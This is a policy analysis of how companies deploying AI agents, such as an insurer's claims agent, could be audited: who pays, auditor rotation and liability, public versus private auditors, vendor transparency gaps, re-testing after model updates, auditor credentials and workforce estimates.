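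The audited companies could pay for the audits, as long as the money goes through a common fund. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. If 100,000 deployers each paid £500 a year, the fund would have £50 million, enough for 1,000 audits at £50,000 each. Only 1% of the deployers would be audited each year, but the regulator could choose those whose agents could do the most damage. Many low-risk companies would object, with some justification, to paying for audits of riskier ones.

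Insurers could also pay for audits, and Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong reasons to want accurate results. As with AIUC's insurance, those reasons apply only to losses the insurer covers.

#### Rotation

Gujarat's old system already had mandatory rotation, which barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years, but auditors still passed many factories that exceeded pollution limits. The old system might have been even worse without rotation, but an auditor who must soon give up one client still has a reason to please the next.

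Changing auditors often is also expensive in AI, because each new auditor has to learn how the agent, the vendor's software and the company's own systems fit together. Less knowledge might be lost with a five-year limit and a period when the old and new auditors overlap. Rotation would probably be most useful alongside re-inspection, with the new auditor repeating a sample of the previous one's tests.

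#### Liability

Liability would let people who relied on a careless audit recover some of their losses from the auditor. It works best when the loss is large and easy to trace. If an auditor certified that the claims agent couldn't pay more than £500 and the agent then sent £2 million to a thief, the insurer's lawyers would check the audit report for grounds to sue the auditor.

They would have a weaker case if the insurer had raised the limit after the audit, or if the report's scope excluded the payment system. An auditor could therefore reduce the risk of a lawsuit by narrowing the audit's scope and listing many exceptions. Liability is most useful where the law also sets a minimum scope, so that auditors can't protect themselves by leaving out the riskiest parts of the system.

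## Who has the skills, access and staff to audit deployers

Assigning auditors at random and paying them fixed fees can remove their reasons to lie. But an honest auditor may still not know how to test an AI agent by attacking it, may have no right to examine the vendor's part of it, or may have too many companies to visit. Other industries have faced the same problems. Some rely mainly on government inspectors, while others leave most of the work to private firms.

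### How nine other regimes divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU, to work out who should audit the developers of advanced AI. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each regime, the paper records who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

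They turned the comparison into three steps for a government to follow:

1. **Decide how critical the audit is.** It is more critical if it involves sensitive information, if the company's claims are costly to verify, if the risks are uncertain, or if a failure could seriously harm third parties. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. **Work out who can do it efficiently.** This depends on who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them. If there are many audits to do and they don't involve very sensitive information, private firms can do them.
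3. **Pick the type of auditor that fits both answers.**

Aviation and radio devices are near opposite ends of the range of government involvement in audits. The US aviation regulator takes part in all three stages of certifying an aircraft, and Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 of its staff do this work. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government, with fewer than 30 staff, mainly checks the auditors. A faulty radio device usually does much less harm than a faulty aircraft, and testing it doesn't require long trials. There are also far too many types of device for a public body to test them all.

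The pattern has exceptions. The main text describes the information in radio audits as less sensitive, but the appendix rates it "high" because of export controls, so sensitivity can't explain the contrast with aviation. Power grids fit the pattern even less well. A grid failure could be catastrophic and the audits involve highly sensitive information, yet the federal regulator mostly just helps develop the standards. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics and history also shape these regimes. They didn't measure how well any of the regimes work, so the comparison shows what governments have done in similar situations but not whether they were right.

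For AI developers, the study recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the deepest tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. It suggests that private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmark tests. An audit of a deployer is mostly governance and security work, which seems to favour private auditors. However, the study did not cover audits of products built on a model, such as the home insurer's claims agent.

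### An insurer, a hospital and a power company

The three steps lead to different answers depending on the deployer. The table applies them to the claims agent, a hospital's note-taking software and an agent that adjusts a power company's grid. The ratings are judgements, not results from the study.

| | Insurer's claims agent | Hospital's note-taking software | Power company's grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
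| Harm to third parties | Lost money, usually limited by the £500 cap | Injury, for example from a wrong dose in a note | A regional blackout |
| Uncertainty | Low for payments, higher for wrongly refused claims | Fairly high, because it depends on whether doctors notice mistakes | High, because serious failures are rare |
| Cost of verification | Moderate | High, because clinicians must compare notes with consultations | High, because nobody can safely attack the live grid |
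| Sensitivity | Customers' letters | Medical records | Details that could help a saboteur |
| Number of similar audits | Large | Many hospitals, but fewer products | Small |
| Suitable auditor | A licensed private firm | A public body for the product, private firms for each hospital | Government inspectors, or specialists they appoint |

The insurer probably shouldn't choose its own auditor. Stein and colleagues would allow this only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The payment limit may meet those conditions, but prompt injection doesn't yet. A regulator could instead assign a licensed firm, which would also deal with lenient auditors.

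A public body could test the hospital's note-taking product once for all hospitals, much as the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices. Private auditors could then check what differs between hospitals, such as who can see the notes and whether doctors read them before signing. A chatbot that only gives the hospital's visiting hours would need neither the test nor the checks.

Public inspection of the power company's agent would be a bigger change, because grid regulation relies heavily on private checks. But it would be practical because there are few power companies, and the test results could be dangerous if they leaked, which is another reason to favor it.

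In all three cases, internal auditors could collect much of the evidence, as long as someone independent judges it.

### What the supplier withholds

None of these auditors can get information from a deployer if the deployer doesn't have it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used AI agents, including 13 business platforms for automating work. It found safety documents about the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Most other companies in the index build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

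Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25. The gaps were biggest for business platforms, where 66% of the safety entries had no public information, compared with 44% for chat products. This is a problem for deployers, because these platforms are designed for them.

HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies set up agents for sales and customer service, is a typical example. HubSpot has SOC 2 documents and hired a firm to try to break in, but it hasn't published the firm's method or results. The researchers also found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent. They describe a deployed agent like this as a joint product in which neither side can fully see the other's part. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will connect to an agent, and the customers can't inspect the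 model's behaviour.

The index covers only what was public on 31 December 2025. A vendor may show a large customer test reports that it doesn't publish, and some companies may have tested their agents thoroughly without saying so publicly. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised products, so it doesn't describe the insurer's claims agent directly.

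An auditor can still run many of the tests on the claims agent without the vendor's help. For example, the auditor can check the payment system's daily ceiling or, if the contract allows it, attack a copy of the agent. It is much harder to find out whether the vendor trained the agent on other customers' letters or has already seen an attack succeed elsewhere.

Customers can reduce the gap by asking for access before they sign. The insurer's contract could give its auditor confidential access to the vendor's test reports and incident records, and require the vendor to obtain similar information from the developer. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power for this, so a regulator may have to require it. When the vendor refuses, the auditor should list the missing evidence and withhold a clean opinion if that evidence could change the conclusion.

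### When the system changes

Even an auditor with full access tests a system that may soon change. Suppose the vendor updates the model behind the claims agent at unpredictable times, six times a year on average, and each update invalidates the attack tests. If an auditor tests the agent every *T* years and there are *λ* updates a year, the results apply to the running model for an average of (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*) of the time. That is about 17% with yearly tests, or two months in twelve, and still only about 52% with quarterly tests.

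Fortunately, most changes affect only some of the findings:

- **A new model version** means repeating the attack tests and having experienced handlers decide a fresh sample of claims, but not repeating the test of the payment ceiling.
- **A new tool** also means checking permissions and where the data goes.
- **A higher payment limit** mainly affects the approval step and the amount a thief could steal.

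There are three ways to keep an audit up to date. The costs in the table are assumptions for the claims agent, with six changes a year.

| Approach | Yearly work | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit every year | 40 auditor-days | Changes between visits |
| Re-test after each change | 5 days each, or 30 in total | Changes that nobody reports, and new attacks on an unchanged system |
| Continuous monitoring | About 17 days of staff time, at half an hour per working day, plus software | Anything the software doesn't measure |

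Re-testing depends on the auditor hearing about each change. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, selects a model automatically, so a company may not know the model has changed unless HubSpot tells it. Monitoring can catch some unreported changes because the agent starts to behave differently. But monitoring can't easily show whether the agent was right to refuse a claim for a stolen bicycle.

The insurer would probably do best to combine all three. Software would check permissions and limits every night, and the insurer's staff would run the re-tests. An outside auditor would come once a year, repeat some of those tests and look for changes that the staff had not re-tested. This takes more work than a yearly audit, but far less than a full audit after every update.

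The rules for certifiers provide for some auditing between full certifications. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, includes sections on surveillance and "special audits" in that period (ISO, 2025). ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that a 2024 revision of the rules for ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers added requirements on audit time when a company extends its certificate's scope. But a new model in a system the certificate already covers may not count as an extension.

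### Training and credentials

Few people can do all of this work alone. An audit of the claims agent needs someone who can attack language models, someone who understands access rights and logs, and someone who has settled insurance claims. Using salaries as a rough measure of scarcity, Stein and colleagues found that deep learning engineers earn $150,000 to $182,000, while cybersecurity analysts earn about $120,000. This helps auditors of deployers, who mostly need security and sector expertise rather than the ability to analyse a model's inner workings.

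In 2024, NTIA found that the supply of capable evaluators was not keeping pace with AI. Anthropic told the agency that much of the talent for adversarial testing worked inside private AI labs. NTIA also said that strict independence rules for auditors would disqualify many of the few people with the right skills, at least at first, and probably raise prices. Looser rules would increase the supply but could make the audits less effective.

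Credentials can create a similar problem. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that organisations selling AI audit qualifications might compete by making them cheaper and quicker to obtain. They wanted governments to set a minimum level of training. NTIA raised the opposite risk, that a small group of gatekeepers could keep capable people out.

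ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the standard includes competence criteria because this certification market is new. It also covers the use of outside technical experts, so an audit team could bring in a claims handler or a nurse. But the standard is for audits against ISO/IEC 42001, and someone could be good at reviewing AI policies without ever having attacked an agent to test its security.

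The Defense Department's cybersecurity programme, CMMC, has a clearer career path. ISACA describes a ladder from practitioner to assessor to lead assessor, in which practitioners who pass a background check can help with assessments before they qualify to make final decisions. Each assessment needs a lead assessor, a second assessor and a third who reviews the quality of the work, according to Summit 7's *The Numbers Behind CMMC Assessment Capacity*. An AI scheme could copy this structure and add a practical exam in which candidates must find weaknesses planted in an agent.

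Someone also has to check the firms that employ the assessors. A CMMC assessment firm must meet 12 requirements before it can start work, according to a January 2025 audit by the department's inspector general, the DoD OIG (2025). The audit found weaknesses in how officials enforced them. The legal analysis *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* explains that one of the audit's ten recommendations was a quality check to confirm that a firm had met all 12 requirements before it was authorised.

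### How many auditors it would take

CMMC also gives an idea of how fast a new auditing profession can grow. Secureframe, a compliance software company, reported 759 certified assessors at 103 authorised firms in March 2026. By June the number of assessors had risen by a third to 1,013, according to Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready*.

Summit 7, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, argues that assessors are not in short supply. It estimates that even with half of them inactive, they could have completed about 405 assessments in June, but they completed only 279. However, ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that the Government Accountability Office questioned whether there would be enough assessors for the roughly 80,000 contractors that need level 2 certification.

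Both could be right. Most contractors haven't asked for an assessment yet, so the assessors have time to spare. But assessing 80,000 companies every three years means about 2,200 assessments a month, more than five times Summit 7's estimate for June. If the number of assessors stopped growing, the first round would take over 16 years.

A similar calculation for AI deployers is:

auditors needed = companies audited per year × auditor-days per audit ÷ audit days per auditor per year

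Britain, for example, has more than 5 million organisations. If 21% of them use AI tools, about a million are deployers. This is probably an overestimate, because many of the 5 million are one-person businesses, but it is a useful upper figure.

Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives 3.5 auditor-days for an organisation that uses AI and has up to ten people in AI-related roles, rising to 9 auditor-days for 126 to 175 people. Sensiba attributes these figures to ISO/IEC 42006. They cover an audit of the management system, so testing the agent itself would take extra time.

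At the other extreme, Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists how much work it takes to audit advanced AI. Their estimates for a cybersecurity audit of a developer add up to between 3.5 and 9 person-months, or roughly 70 to 180 working days. Auditing most deployers should take much less work.

The low case here assumes 10 days per audit (3.5 on management and 6.5 on tests) and 160 audit days a year per auditor. The high case assumes 40 days per audit and 120 audit days a year per auditor, with more time for training, travel and reports.

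| Deployers audited each year | Auditors needed, low case | Auditors needed, high case |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 333,000 |
| The riskiest 5% (50,000) | 3,100 | 16,700 |
| The riskiest 1% (10,000) | 630 | 3,300 |

Auditing every deployer every year is not feasible, because even the low case would need about 60 times as many auditors as CMMC had assessors in June. Auditing the riskiest 1% every year looks achievable within a few years, although the 3,300 people needed in the high case would be hard to find with the right mix of skills. Auditing those companies every three years would cut the number of auditors needed to between about 210 and 1,100, but each audit would be out of date for longer. If outside auditors also had to do 30 days of re-tests at each company every year, the high case for the riskiest 1% would rise to about 5,800 auditors.

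The choice of companies therefore matters more than the length of the audit. The low and high cases differ by a factor of about five, but auditing 1% of deployers instead of all of them cuts the total by a factor of 100. Regulators could choose the 1% based on what an agent can do and whether anyone can reverse its actions, as the OCC does with its risk tiers for banks.

Market prices for such audits aren't well established. At an assumed £1,200 a day, each audit would cost £12,000 to £48,000, and auditing 10,000 companies would cost £120 million to £480 million a year.

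Government inspectors could inspect the most dangerous tenth of this group. Inspecting 1,000 companies a year would take 63 to 333 inspectors, fewer than the roughly 1,200 people who do this kind of work on medical devices in the US. But the government would have to pay enough to keep them, since they would have the skills that AI companies and private auditors want.

Shared audits of vendors would save more time than any of these adjustments. If the 50,000 riskiest deployers bought their agents from 200 vendors, a 60-day audit of each vendor would take 12,000 days. If that saved five days at every deployer, it would save 250,000 days. The net saving of 238,000 days equals the yearly work of about 2,000 auditors in the high case. This would work only if the vendors let deployers' auditors see the full reports, so access would still be a problem.

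### What small companies could do instead

A ten-person company can't spend £48,000 on an audit, and most don't need to. A company that only drafts text with a chatbot could reasonably do nothing beyond ordinary security. A small company with an agent that can spend money or delete data could cover the worst risks in an afternoon:

- give the agent its own account, without the right to delete live data
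- keep a backup that the agent's keys can't reach
- set a daily spending limit in the bank or payment system, not just in the agent's instructions
- practise switching the agent off.

Vendors could make this easier by selling agents with these limits switched on by default. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents often leave safeguards to the customer, and a small company is less likely than a bank to have someone who knows how to set them up.

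Somebody should check a sample of self-assessments, because they are often too generous. A one-day remote check could cover the agent's permissions, the backup and the off switch. Checking a random tenth of the million deployers each year would take 100,000 days of work. That would require about 630 auditors in the low case, as many as it would take to fully audit the riskiest 1%. A regulator could start with a tenth as many auditors and check 10,000 companies a year.

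Random checks could also pick a company like PocketOS, which might not be among the riskiest 1% because car rental bookings don't sound dangerous.
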